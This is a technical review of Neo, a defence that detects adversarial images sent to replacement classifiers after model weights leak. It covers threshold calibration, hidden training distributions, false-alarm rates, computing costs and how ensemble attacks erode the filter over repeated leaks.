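Under this rule, the owner needs scores from at least 19 benign pictures for a 5% rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the threshold becomes infinite.

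The guarantee holds on average over all the validation sets the owner might have drawn, so a particular threshold can do somewhat worse. Yun and colleagues set a threshold on 5,000 pictures for a nominal rate of 5% and measured a rate of 5.58% on another 5,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.98% to 6.25%.

A change in the ordinary queries is a larger problem. When Yun and colleagues applied severe but harmless shifts to the pictures, a threshold set on the original pictures could flag too many of the shifted ones. Setting a new threshold on pictures from the shifted source brought the false positive rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% across the five shifts tested. A clinic that bought a new camera might therefore need to recalibrate the filter even if nothing had leaked.

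The owner also has to recalibrate after every leak, because the deployed model has changed and the filter now takes the maximum over one more leaked version. The extra version makes ordinary pictures more likely to score highly.

Suppose the replacement gives an ordinary photograph's label a probability of 0.55. If two leaked versions give it 0.58 and 0.62, the score is 0.12. If a third gives it 0.90, the score rises to 0.49. With the same replacement, adding a leaked version can raise a picture's score but never lower it.

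If benign scores rise, the owner has to raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, which lets more confident attacks through. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, lowers the limit on the replacement's confidence from 74% to 67%. Shan and colleagues report that the threshold changes little in practice, because the loss differences of benign pictures stay small on every version.

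Recalibrating takes little work compared with training, since it only requires running the validation pictures through each model. An owner can train several versions in advance and deploy the next one as soon as they discover a leak (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*). If the owner also fixes the order of the versions in advance, they could calculate all the thresholds then too, because each threshold depends only on benign pictures and the versions that come before it.

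### The cost of keeping retired models

The filter needs the leaked versions for every query, so the owner can't move them offline with the training data. The next attacker to break in therefore gets all the earlier versions along with the current one, which would be eight models after seven leaks.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it faster and easier to collect the models for an ensemble attack, which uses several leaked versions at once. Their threat model already assumes that the attacker has every leaked version, so their experiments account for this exposure. However, the filter's design lets an attacker get all of those versions in one intrusion, when it would otherwise take several.

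Running the old models also takes time. On one graphics card, a CIFAR10 model takes 5 milliseconds to classify a picture, and an ImageNet model, which chooses among 1,000 classes, takes 13. Shan and colleagues report times of 35 and 91 milliseconds after seven leaks.

Both figures are exactly seven times the running time of one model, but the procedure requires eight passes, one through the replacement and seven through the leaked versions. Running all eight in sequence should take about 40 and 104 milliseconds. The computation grows linearly with the number of leaks.

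This would hardly matter to a clinic with 10,000 photographs a week, which could process all of them in under 20 minutes at 104 milliseconds each. A busy online platform would need about eight times the computing power it used before. It could run the models in parallel on several graphics cards to answer faster, but the total computation would be the same.

Storage grows in the same way. After seven leaks, the retired versions add seven times the size of the deployed model. For comparison, Yun and colleagues calculated how much storage other detectors add to a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR10. Their own adds 1.49 times the classifier's size, and three earlier ones add 4.81, 11.91 and 22.02 times. Even after seven leaks, Neo therefore adds less than the two largest of these detectors, but its storage grows with every leak while theirs stays fixed.

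An owner could avoid these drawbacks by deploying replacement models without the filter, but the protection would be much weaker. Ding and colleagues trained a sequence of models to make attacks transfer less well between them. Against the eighth CIFAR10 version, ensemble PGD attacks built on the earlier versions succeeded 75.2% of the time without Neo's filter and 22.5% with it.

### A design that would not need the old models

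Shan and colleagues considered a version of the filter that uses only the replacement model. For each query, it would change the pixels step by step, as an attacker does, to find a nearby picture with a lower loss. If the loss fell by a large amount, the query was probably near a minimum but not at it, as an attack built on a slightly different model would be. The filter would use the size of the drop to estimate the maximum loss difference.

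Suppose an attack has a loss of 0.02 on the leaked version and 0.60 on the replacement. If the search finds a nearby picture with a loss of 0.02 on the replacement, the estimated gap is 0.58, which matches the true loss difference. The server wouldn't need to store any retired models, and its computation wouldn't grow with each leak.

Shan and colleagues rejected this design for two reasons. It assumes that minimums reach similar depths on different versions, which may not be true. It could also miss an attack that the leaked version would have exposed. For example, if the lowest loss near the attack were 0.30 on the replacement, the estimate would fall to 0.30, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the query.

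The search is also too slow, because each step requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Computing that gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, so a 20-step search would take more computation than running a picture through 20 leaked versions. The service would have to run this search for every query, even if only one version had leaked.

The search might also fail to separate attacks from ordinary pictures that are hard to classify, a difficulty that Shan and colleagues do not mention. White-box attacks succeed because a small change to almost any picture can make a model confident in a chosen label, and the search would make the same kind of change. If the model gave an ordinary mole photograph a probability of 0.55 for "mole", the search could probably raise that close to 1. The estimated gap would then be about 0.60, the same as for an attack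 whose label had a probability of 0.55. A leaked version avoids this mistake because it evaluates the photograph as it arrived, and gives "mole" a probability of only 0.60.

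## How are replacement models made different enough from leaked ones?

A replacement version must have almost the same loss as the leaked versions on ordinary pictures, but a noticeably higher loss on attacks. The versions learn from the same task data, so it is fairly easy to make them agree on ordinary pictures but hard to make them differ on attacks.

The owner also needs many possible versions, because an attacker who could guess the next one could build attacks on it in advance. Shan and colleagues meet these needs by adding secret extra pictures, which they call hidden distributions, to each version's training data. Ding and colleagues later chose the extra pictures more carefully so that fewer attacks transfer.

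### Hidden pictures for every label

Shan and colleagues illustrate the idea with stop signs. Suppose a service sorts pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR10, which include ships and trucks but no traffic signs. When training one version, the owner adds photographs of stop signs labelled "ship", so the model learns to classify stop signs as ships. For the next version, the owner might use speed-limit signs instead. Both versions still recognise real ships, but each has also had to fit pictures that were not in the other's training data.

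Each label gets its own hidden distribution, so the owner might add pictures of yield signs to the truck label. Adding stop signs to several labels at once would give the model contradictory answers for the same kind of picture, which could destabilise training. A task with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 hidden distributions per version, but the owner can reuse them in later versions by assigning them to different labels.

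The owner trains each version from scratch, with the same architecture and training settings, by looking for the weights θ that minimise

Σ_task ℓ(y, F_θ(x)) + λ · Σ_l Σ_hidden(l) ℓ(l, F_θ(x)).

The first sum is the total loss ℓ of the model F_θ over the task pictures x, each with its true label y. For each label l, the double sum adds the loss on every picture in that label's hidden distribution, with l as the correct answer. The weight λ controls how much the hidden pictures count. A very large λ would make the model fit them but do worse on the task.

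To avoid collecting new photographs for every version, the team uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a realistic picture of a face. For each hidden distribution, the owner picks a random mean between −0.5 and 0.5 for each number, then draws many lists around those means with a standard deviation of 0.3. Because similar lists produce similar faces, the GAN turns these lists into a set of faces that resemble one another.

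These faces are unrelated to skin lesions or the CIFAR10 classes. It is less clear that they are unrelated to another test task, recognising the faces of 1,283 people. In that task, the model must also learn to assign each person's label to a set of generated faces that don't show that person.

### Why the features have to overlap

A generated face looks nothing like a speckled photograph of a melanoma, so training on faces can affect the photograph's loss only through features that the network uses for both. But the network may learn separate features for the task and for the faces. The features for moles could then be much the same in every version, and an attacker who targeted only those could build attacks that fit the leaked version and its replacement about equally well.

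To prevent this, Shan and colleagues entangle the features. They add a term to the training loss that draws the hidden pictures and the task pictures with the same label towards the same region of the network's internal feature space. The term, called soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL), is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σ_i ln(S_i / A_i),

where N is the number of training pictures. S_i adds up e^(−d²) over all other pictures with the same label as picture i, where d is their distance from it. A_i adds up the same quantity over all other pictures, whatever their label. The loss is low when each picture's nearest neighbours share its label.

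Suppose a mole photograph has only two neighbours, a melanoma photograph at a squared distance of 1 and a generated face labelled "mole" at a squared distance of 4. The ratio S_i / A_i is 0.05, and the photograph contributes 3.05 to the sum. If training moves the face to a squared distance of 0.25, the ratio rises to 0.68 and the contribution falls to 0.39. Training therefore favours representing the face much like a mole.

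The appendix that gives the formula defines the distances between training inputs rather than between their features, but training can't change the distance between two fixed pictures. It also describes the term as bringing together data from the same dataset, which would keep the faces apart from the moles. The main text says both kinds of data should end up in the same feature space, so the version in this report is probably the intended one.

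### The cost in accuracy

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions for each of their four tasks and compared them with a standard model trained without hidden pictures. The ± figures are standard deviations across the versions.

| Task | Standard model | Neo's versions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 92.1% | 91.4% ± 0.2 |
| Skin lesions | 83.3% | 82.9% ± 0.5 |
| Face recognition | 99.5% | 99.3% ± 0.0 |
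| ImageNet | 78.5% | 77.9% ± 0.4 |

The largest loss is 0.7 percentage points, slightly above the paper's stated maximum of 0.6. The skin-lesion figures are less certain than they look, because the paper reports Neo's accuracy on that task as 87% when comparing it with other defences.

The filter needs two versions to agree on each picture, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that. The benign scores on CIFAR10 stay below 0.5 after one leak, which is more direct evidence of agreement.

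### How different the hidden pictures need to be

Shan and colleagues also tested how close two hidden distributions can be before the filter stops working. They trained pairs of model versions on very similar sets of faces. They measured the distance between the sets by summing the absolute differences between their 512 means. When this distance exceeded 0.4, the filter caught more than 98% of attacks.

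The distance between two hidden distributions can be as large as 512. If the owner draws each mean uniformly, the distance will be about 171 on average, so there is practically no risk of choosing two that are too close. The owner also has plenty of distributions to choose from, since setting each mean to −0.5 or 0.5 already gives 2^512 of them, all at least 1 apart.

The threshold of 0.4 is surprisingly low. Spread evenly over 512 numbers, it is a difference of less than 0.001 in each mean, while the numbers vary by 0.3 within each set. The two sets of faces would be almost impossible to tell apart, so their content can hardly explain why the filter works so well. More likely, even a tiny change in the training data leads the optimisation to different weights, and so to a model with slightly different weak points.

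If this is right, hidden distributions may matter less for the size of the gap than their role in Neo suggests. The filter caught some attacks even when the two versions had identical training data and starting weights. The team attributes this to rounding differences in the graphics card's arithmetic, which can vary from run to run. But catching some attacks is weak evidence of a gap, since a filter that flagged 5% of queries at random would also catch about 5% of attacks.

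### Choosing hidden data that reduces transfer

Neo chooses its hidden distributions at random, and attacks still transfer between model versions at a high rate. To reduce this transfer, Ding and colleagues, who include several of Neo's developers, build all the hidden pictures for a label around a single point in feature space. They choose the point by testing how well the resulting model resists attacks.

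The method starts with an ordinary model trained only on the task data. To protect the label "mole", the owner takes the features of a picture at the edge of one of the classes and multiplies them by a number between 1.1 and 1.5 to get a point further out. The owner then generates 2,000 pictures with a GAN and changes their pixels until the ordinary model's features for each one closely match that point. This resembles building an adversarial example, except that there is no limit on how much a pixel may change. Finally, the owner labels the pictures "mole" and trains a new version from scratch on these and the task data.

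In most of the experiments, the hidden pictures amount to 20% of the ordinary training pictures for the protected label. Using 10% or 30% made little difference.

Hidden pictures built around several points could pull the boundary between two labels in several directions, and the effects might partly cancel out. A single point pulls the boundary in one direction, which the owner can vary from version to version. Ding and colleagues also expect one point to disturb the task less than several.

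### Why a random choice often fails

The team bases its argument for choosing the point carefully on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. The SVM encloses each class's training points in the smallest convex shape, finds the shortest line between the two shapes, and draws its boundary at a right angle through the middle of that line.

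In the example, the training points form two circles of radius 1, a "plus" class centred at (100, 0) and a "minus" class centred at (−100, 0). Without hidden data, the boundary is a vertical line halfway between them. A hidden point labelled "plus" below the horizontal axis stretches the plus shape downwards and tilts the boundary, so that some minus points below the axis are classified as plus. A hidden point above the axis does the same for minus points above it.

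The attacker wants a point that belongs to the minus class but falls on the plus side of the boundary. Ding and colleagues call the set of such points the attackable region. They define transfer from a leaked version to its replacement as the fraction, by area, of the leaked version's attackable region that overlaps the replacement's.

In one worked example, the two boundaries have slopes of 7 and −7 and cross at x = 0.1. Each version has an attackable region with an area of about 61. One region is below the axis and the other is above it. The regions don't overlap, so no attack transfers.

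If the owner picks the hidden points at random, there is a 50% chance that both fall on the same side of the axis. The boundaries then tilt the same way and the regions usually overlap. For example, suppose the replacement's boundary also has a slope of 7 but sits 12 units lower. Its attackable region has an area of about 21 and lies inside the leaked version's. By the paper's definition, 35% of attacks on the leaked version transfer to the replacement. If the owner had deployed the two versions in the opposite order, all attacks on the leaked one would transfer.

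In this setting, choosing versions carefully can remove transfer completely only for a short time. Each version tilts to one of two sides, so at least two of any three must tilt the same way.

A neural network's decision boundaries can move in many directions, and there is no simple geometric rule for choosing among them. Ding and colleagues tested whether feature points further from the earlier ones, or from the task data, produced versions with less transfer. They found no meaningful correlation between transfer and any of three distance measures.

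To choose a replacement, the owner trains a pool of 50 candidate models from different feature points, builds PGD attacks on the leaked versions, and deploys the candidate on which the fewest attacks succeed. After the next leak, the owner repeats the test with the remaining candidates. The search is greedy, meaning it picks the best next version without planning for later ones, because the owner can't know how many leaks there will be.

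### Transfer rates and training cost

Ding and colleagues selected a sequence of eight model versions for each of three tasks. They built PGD attacks on one version at a time, kept those that succeeded, and tried them on another version. The table gives the mean transfer rate and the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Task | Mean transfer between single versions | Accuracy of an ordinary model | Accuracy of the versions |
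|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 19% | 92.1% | 91.4% ± 0.2 |
| Skin lesions | 13% | 88.7% | 90.5% ± 0.5 |
| Face recognition | 2% | 98.9% | 98.6% ± 0.4 |

Accuracy on skin lesions went up. The team suggests that the hidden pictures helped the model generalise, since this task has few training examples. The CIFAR10 accuracies and their standard deviations match Neo's exactly, even though the hidden data, the number of versions and the training settings all differ. This could be a coincidence, but the second set of figures may not be an independent measurement.

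The low transfer rates partly reflect selection, because the greedy search keeps the best candidates, but most models in the pool also resisted transferred attacks fairly well. The team picked one CIFAR10 model with low average transfer to the others and treated it as leaked. Fewer than 20% of its attacks transferred to each of 25 of the other 49 models, and fewer than 40% transferred to any single model.

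These rates are far below Neo's 86.6%, but most of these experiments protect a single label and test only attacks aimed at it, whereas Neo gives every label a hidden distribution. A clinic that protected only "mole" would have no evidence about attacks aimed at other labels. The team did not try ImageNet because training a pool of models would have taken too long, and it notes that protecting many labels at once also takes a lot of resources.

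The pool accounts for most of the computing time. The times below combine the paper's figures for training and for generating hidden pictures on one graphics card.

| Task | One ordinary model | Pool of 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 12 minutes | 11 hours |
| Skin lesions | 32 minutes | 58 hours |
| Face recognition | 21 minutes | 34 hours |

Selecting each further version from the pool takes less than 15 minutes. TRS, the earlier method for training groups of models with little transfer between them, needed more than 100 minutes on CIFAR10 to train eight models for one pass through the data, compared with 29 minutes for all 50 candidates.

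Neo needs only one training run per version, but it depends on the filter to stop the attacks that transfer. With the follow-up's versions, most single-version attacks fail, and the service returns a useful answer instead of blocking the query. An owner can use both methods together. But the greedy search selects versions only by how many attacks succeed, so it may not favour those on which the remaining attacks have a large loss difference.

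### Would an ordinary update be enough?

Many companies already retrain their models regularly. If an ordinary update produced a large enough optimality gap, an owner could run the filter without any hidden data. The available studies provide only indirect evidence on this, because they measure whether attacks transfer, while the filter needs an optimality gap on the attacks that do transfer.

Some results suggest that retraining alone changes a model's weak points. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compared models that had the same architecture, training process and accuracy but different starting weights. The same attack produced quite different adversarial examples for each model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that small attacks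 on a file-type classifier succeeded 90% of the time against the model they were built on but 35% of the time against a separately trained copy.

Updates can also change which attacks work without making a model weaker overall. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) simulated updates by replacing one model with another. Some adversarial examples that had failed against the old model succeeded against the new one, even when the new model was more robust on average. Two models can therefore respond differently to the same attack without hidden data.

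Other results, however, suggest that the choice of seed has little effect on transfer. Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations worked about as well on copies of a network trained from a different seed. *TREND* (2020) trained ten copies of the same network on CIFAR10 from different seeds and counted how many adversarial images transferred. The count was about 8,166, give or take 104.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, mattered more in the same study. Attacks built on models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) transferred well to models trained with Adam, another common optimiser, but attacks built on the Adam models did not transfer well to the SGD ones. If the leaked model was trained with Adam, training the replacement with SGD might therefore make attacks built on the leaked model less likely to work.

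Ding and colleagues argue that changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data is not enough, because models trained on the same data tend to converge to similar solutions. Their example uses a linear SVM, which reaches the same boundary whatever its starting point, so it doesn't show that the claim holds for neural networks, which can reach many different solutions. In their tests on neural networks, their own method reduced transfer more than either change did.

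The size of the attack may explain part of the disagreement. Nasr's team changed only ten bytes of each file, and an attack that barely crosses the leaked model's boundary will fail if the boundary moves slightly. Gupta's team built each perturbation for 20 pictures at once, and these perturbations are more likely to survive such a shift.

In Neo's test with nearly identical hidden distributions, the filter still caught more than 98% of attacks, which is the best indirect evidence for a usable gap in loss. But those models were trained on hidden pictures, and Shan and colleagues report no comparison with versions trained on the task data alone. An owner could run that comparison without new data by training a second model from a different seed, building attacks on the first, and comparing the two models' losses on those attacks. For CIFAR10, the extra model would take about 12 minutes to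 train.

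## How well does the filter separate attacks from benign inputs after one leak?

After a single leak, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks when it flagged 5% of ordinary pictures, and at least 98.9% when it flagged 1%. Shan and colleagues measured this on four image tasks with three attack methods. Even so, most flags would be false alarms in a service where attacks are rare. The experiment also lacks a comparison with the simplest alternative, flagging any picture the replacement model is unsure about.

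### The experiment

The four tasks differ widely in number of labels and image size. All the networks are convolutional, an older design that scans an image for small learned patterns.

| Task | Labels | Picture size in pixels | Training pictures | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | ResNet-18 |
| Skin lesions (SkinCancer) | 7 | 224 × 224 | 50,000 | ResNet-101 |
| Face recognition (YTFace) | 1,283 | 224 × 224 | 375,645 | ResNet-101 |
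| ImageNet | 1,000 | 299 × 299 | 1,281,167 | Inception ResNet |

The figure of 50,000 skin-lesion pictures is odd, because the dataset contains only about 10,000. The rest may be altered copies, such as rotated or cropped versions.

For each test, the team picked one of a task's 100 trained versions at random to be the leaked version and another to be the replacement. They built attacks on the leaked version with PGD, CW and EAD, and sent the attacks to the replacement. The results for each task and attack method are averages over 500 inputs.

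Replacing the model lowered the attacks' success rate only from 97.2% to 86.6%, which left most of them for the filter to catch.

### How far apart the scores were

On CIFAR10, Shan and colleagues compared the scores of 500 ordinary test pictures with those of attacks built from the same pictures. All three attacks scored consistently higher than the ordinary pictures, whose scores stayed below 0.5.

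The plot shows only the 5th to 95th percentiles, so a few benign images may have scored above 0.5. The 95th percentile of benign scores is also the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, which means the CIFAR10 threshold was probably no higher than 0.5.

CW and EAD attacks scored higher than PGD attacks. The team attributes this to the stronger attacks overfitting the leaked version more. But nearly all PGD attacks already have a loss close to zero on the leaked version, which leaves little room for a better fit, so the higher scores must come mostly from a higher loss on the replacement. CW and EAD are designed to keep the change to the picture small, which may leave it closer to the replacement's boundary between labels, where its predictions are less certain.

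### How many attacks the filter caught

The table gives the filter success rate at a 5% false positive rate.

| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Skin lesions | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Face recognition | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

One picture in 500 is 0.2 percentage points, so the best and worst results in the table differ by only about three pictures, too few to rank the tasks. But PGD has the lowest rate in every row, which is consistent with its lower scores on CIFAR10.

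The AUC was above 99.4% for every task and attack. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced the worst filter success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. That change would be worthwhile for most services, because they would miss four more attacks per 1,000 but have only one fifth as many false alarms.

### Which attacks the percentages cover

Shan and colleagues define the filter success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that the filter flags. They also report that about 13% of attacks fail to transfer, and that the filter doesn't flag failed attacks. If all of this applied to the same attacks, the filter could flag at most about 87% of them, yet every rate in the table is above 99%.

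The most likely explanation is that the table covers only attacks that transferred, which are the ones the filter is meant to catch. The team may instead have computed losses for the attacker's target label. That would make the filter flag failed attacks too, but a deployed filter doesn't know that label.

If the table covers only attacks that transferred, about 866 of every 1,000 attacks would fool the replacement without the filter. The filter would miss about 6 of those at the 5% setting and about 10 at the 1% setting, so the attacker's success rate would fall from 86.6% to 1% or less. That is far below the 20% at which Shan and colleagues stop counting a service as recovered. This estimate is approximate because it combines the average transfer rate with the lowest filter success rates.

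### Why most flags would be false alarms

The table applies the lowest published filter success rates to a million queries, with one attack in every 1,000, as in the earlier clinic example.

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Ordinary queries flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 993 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 989 | 9,990 | 9% |

The calculation assumes that all 1,000 attacks transfer. If 13% of them failed and went unflagged, the filter would flag about 860 attacks at either setting, and the shares would fall to 1.7% and 7.9%.

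Catching every attack (a perfect filter success rate) would add only 7 true flags at the 5% setting, against almost 50,000 false ones. For half the flags to be real, attacks would have to make up about one query in 21 at the 5% setting, or one in 100 at the 1% setting. Such rates might occur during a concentrated attack, but probably not in an ordinary week.

If attacks remained at one in 1,000, the owner would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half the flagged queries to be attacks. The calibration rule described earlier needs at least 999 ordinary pictures to reach that rate. A test on 500 ordinary pictures couldn't confirm it, because even if the filter flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 6,000 false alarms per million queries.

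### Blocking queries or reviewing them

Neo blocks the queries it flags, so at the 1% setting one ordinary user in 100 would get no answer, which many services could accept. The replacement models already mislabel about 9% of ordinary CIFAR10 pictures and 17% of skin lesion images, so these refusals would add fairly little to the number of people the service fails. At the 5% setting, five ordinary users in 100 would get no answer, which would be much harder to ignore.

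The filter would refuse some users more often than others. A picture can score highly only if the replacement model is unsure of its label, so the filter would mostly block hard pictures. In a clinic, these might be the unusual lesions for which a doctor most wants a second opinion. Some of the blocked answers would have been wrong, which reduces the harm, but a patient with an unusual lesion might be refused again after taking a new photograph.

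An owner needs stronger evidence to suspend an account than to withhold one answer. At the 1% setting, about 91% of flags would fall on innocent users. Repeated flags on the same user are stronger evidence of an attack. If each ordinary query had an independent 1% chance of a flag, a user who sent 20 pictures would have about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more. But the chances may not be independent, since a clinic with an unusual camera could trigger the filter repeatedly.

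The owner could instead have a person review each flagged picture. At 30 seconds a picture, reviewing those flagged in a million queries would take about 92 hours at the 1% setting and 425 hours at the 5% setting. For skin lesions, the reviewer would have to be a specialist.

A dermatologist's review can correct the model's answer, because a speckled melanoma still looks like a melanoma. The review is much less useful for identifying attackers, because the speckle is too faint to see and the dermatologist can't easily tell an attack from an ordinary picture that the model got wrong.

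### Would the replacement's confidence work as well?

The most important missing comparison is with a filter that uses only the replacement's confidence and needs no leaked versions.

Shan and colleagues compare Neo with four other systems on accuracy and the number of leaks each survives. Three train models so that attacks rarely transfer between them, and the fourth gives each version "trapdoors" that leave a recognisable signature on attacks. They don't compare Neo with a simple confidence threshold, and no later study appears to have done so.

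A confidence threshold could perform about as well as Neo. Most PGD attacks have almost no loss on the leaked version, so both methods would give them nearly the same scores. Neo's advantage would have to come from ordinary images that are hard for both versions, because subtracting the leaked version's loss lowers their scores.

If the replacement is less than 61% confident about 100 of 1,000 ordinary pictures (a loss above 0.5), a confidence filter with that threshold would flag all 100. If the leaked version were about equally unsure of 90 of them, Neo would flag only the other 10 or so. To match that false positive rate, the confidence filter would need a higher loss threshold, which would make it miss more attacks.

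Neo's advantage over a confidence threshold probably varies between tasks. On ImageNet, the replacement models mislabel about 22% of ordinary pictures, so there should be many hard pictures that the leaked version can help identify as benign. In face recognition, the replacements mislabel only 0.7%. If they are also confident about nearly all the faces they label correctly, a confidence threshold might work almost as well as Neo and wouldn't require running old models.

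To make the comparison, the team would only have to plot a second ROC curve from the same data, because the filter already computes the replacement's loss for every query.

Another useful control would be to build attacks on a third version that has not leaked. These attacks should fit the leaked version and the replacement equally well on average, so their loss differences should centre on zero. If the filter flagged most of them, it would be responding to something other than a close fit to the leaked version. If it flagged few, as the theory predicts, the result would support the team's explanation but also confirm that the filter offers little protection against attacks built on other models.

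### Ordinary pictures from a new source

Shan and colleagues do not report how often the filter flags ordinary pictures from a new source, such as a new camera or a different group of patients. Harmless shifts raised the false positive rate of Yun and colleagues' layer-comparison detector, but there is no equivalent measurement for loss differences.

Both versions learn from the same task pictures, so they are more likely to agree on similar pictures than on unfamiliar ones. The hidden distributions could increase disagreement on some pictures. For example, if the owner has trained one version to label a set of generated faces "mole" and the other to label a different set "mole", the two versions might produce quite different probabilities for a patient's photograph that includes part of a face.

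A small change in agreement would matter. If a new camera raised the false positive rate from 1% to 3%, the million queries would produce about 30,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and only 3% of flagged queries would be attacks.

### Untargeted attacks

The main experiment uses only targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong label counts as success. The filter will probably miss an untargeted attack if the two versions assign the input different wrong labels, as in the earlier example of a third type of lesion.

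The nearest evidence comes from tests of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one to find a small change that crosses a boundary. Its original form is untargeted. Shan and colleagues tested it together with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, and they consider both attacks weak. In their combined result on CIFAR10, 37% of the attacks transferred on average, and the filter caught nearly 70% of those.

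About 11% of these attacks would therefore get through, compared with less than 1% in the main experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the team doesn't state how many versions had leaked when it measured the 70%. But the large difference suggests that high catch rates against PGD, CW and EAD don't carry over to every attack method. On the other three tasks, fewer than 12% of the weak attacks transferred.

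DeepFool attacks may be harder to detect than PGD attacks because DeepFool can stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. If the leaked version gives the wrong label a probability of 0.55 and the replacement gives it 0.52, the score is only 0.06, about the same as for a benign image that is hard to classify. PGD usually continues until the leaked version gives the wrong label a probability near 1, which makes the difference between versions much easier to detect.

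### Tasks other than images

All four tasks use images. The loss comparison needs only probabilities, so an owner could compute the same score for a classifier of text, sound or computer files. Creating suitable versions is harder, since Neo relies on an image generator for its hidden distributions. Shan and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work but note that generators exist for them.

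Attacks on text or files would also differ from attacks on images, because an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word or byte. The attack may then stop further from the leaked version's lowest loss, which could make the gap smaller or less regular. The file-type classifier that Nasr and colleagues studied would be a natural test, because some attacks on it also work on a separately trained copy.

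### Tests by other groups and on newer models

No group outside the original laboratory appears to have published a re-test of the filter, and nobody seems to have published results for it on a model from 2025 or 2026. Ding and colleagues used the filter again in 2024, but several of them also developed Neo.

In the closest outside work, *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (2026), Shin, Yun and Bae propose a different defence, which tries to answer suspicious queries correctly instead of blocking them. They keep the leaked model's weights and insert a small module after its first activation layer. They train the module on attacks built on the leaked model, so that it removes the attacks' effects before they reach the deeper layers.

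The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. After one leak, a VGG-16 network with the module classified 90.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 84.8% under one group of standard attacks and 80.0% under a group designed to transfer well.

These figures can't show which defence is better. An error under attack could be an ordinary mistake that the attack didn't cause, and the networks and attack settings differ from Neo's. Neo also avoids some wrong answers by refusing to answer, and the accuracy figures don't measure the downside of those refusals.

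Shin and colleagues compare their method with Neo after repeated leaks, but they take Neo's performance from the 2022 paper instead of running its filter themselves. They also leave vision transformers and foundation models to future work. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, and a foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and that developers adapt to many tasks.

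The filter has not been tested on these models, and two versions adapted from the same foundation model could be more alike than Neo's versions, which might shrink the optimality gap.

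## How long does the filter hold against a persistent attacker?

Neo's filter gets weaker with every leak. On CIFAR10, it caught at least 99.8% of attacks after one leak but 81% after seven. Shan and colleagues estimate that a service can recover from about 7 to 11 leaks, depending on the task and the attack, before attacks succeed more than 20% of the time. In a later test by Ding and colleagues, attacks exceeded that 20% success rate after fewer leaks.

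### How an ensemble attack closes the gap

An attacker who holds several leaked versions can look for one change δ that works on all of them. This is an ensemble attack, and it minimises the average loss for the target label y_t over the i leaked versions:

(1/i) Σ_j ℓ(y_t, F_j(x + δ)).

A speckle lowers every term of this sum if it exploits a weakness common to all the versions, but only one term if it exploits a quirk of the second version, so the search tends to find shared weaknesses. The replacement probably has those weaknesses too, because it learned from the same task data.

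*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) likens attacking more models to training a classifier on more data, which helps the classifier generalise to new pictures. Each additional leaked model acts as another training example, so the adversarial picture overfits less to any one model.

A simple calculation, not in any of these papers, shows how fast the gap might shrink. Suppose each version's loss near the attack equals the squared distance from that version's minimum, and the minimums are independent random points on a line, each with variance σ². An attack on one version sits at that version's minimum, so its loss is zero on that version and averages 2σ² on a new one.

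An ensemble attack on T leaked versions is at the average position of their loss minimums. Its expected loss is σ²(1 − 1/T) on the leaked versions and σ²(1 + 1/T) on a new one, so the average gap between them is 2σ²/T. If σ² is 0.5, the gap falls from 1.00 after one leak to 0.14 after seven, because the expected loss on the new version drops from 1.00 to 0.57 while the average loss on the leaked versions rises from 0 to 0.43.

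The filter does somewhat better than this average because it uses the largest loss difference, which compares the replacement with whichever leaked version fits the attack best. Among seven minimums on a line, one usually lies close to the average position, so the score would fall only to about 0.54. But a real picture can change in thousands of directions, and a version's minimum is unlikely to be close in all of them. The true decline should therefore lie between the two figures.

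*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for targeted attacks. As the number of models T used to craft the attack grows, its expected loss on unseen models approaches the lowest achievable, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that all the models are independent draws from one population, which is roughly true of Neo's versions.

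The team also built attacks on ensembles of 1 to 64 public ImageNet classifiers and tested them on classifiers outside the ensemble. Each doubling of the ensemble raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount and lowered the loss on the unseen classifiers. Those classifiers had many different architectures, so the numbers don't carry over to Neo, but both trends would weaken its filter.

### Lower scores and more missed attacks

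Shan and colleagues measured the maximum loss difference on CIFAR10 with PGD. It fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, a drop of 63%. In the simple calculation above, the average gap falls by 86% and the largest difference by about 46%.

If at least one leaked version assigns the label a probability near 100%, an ensemble attack raises the replacement's probability for that label from about 20% to about 55%. The attack is therefore harder to detect and more likely to succeed against the replacement. If the starting average includes attacks that failed to transfer, the scores of successful attacks fell by less than the average did.

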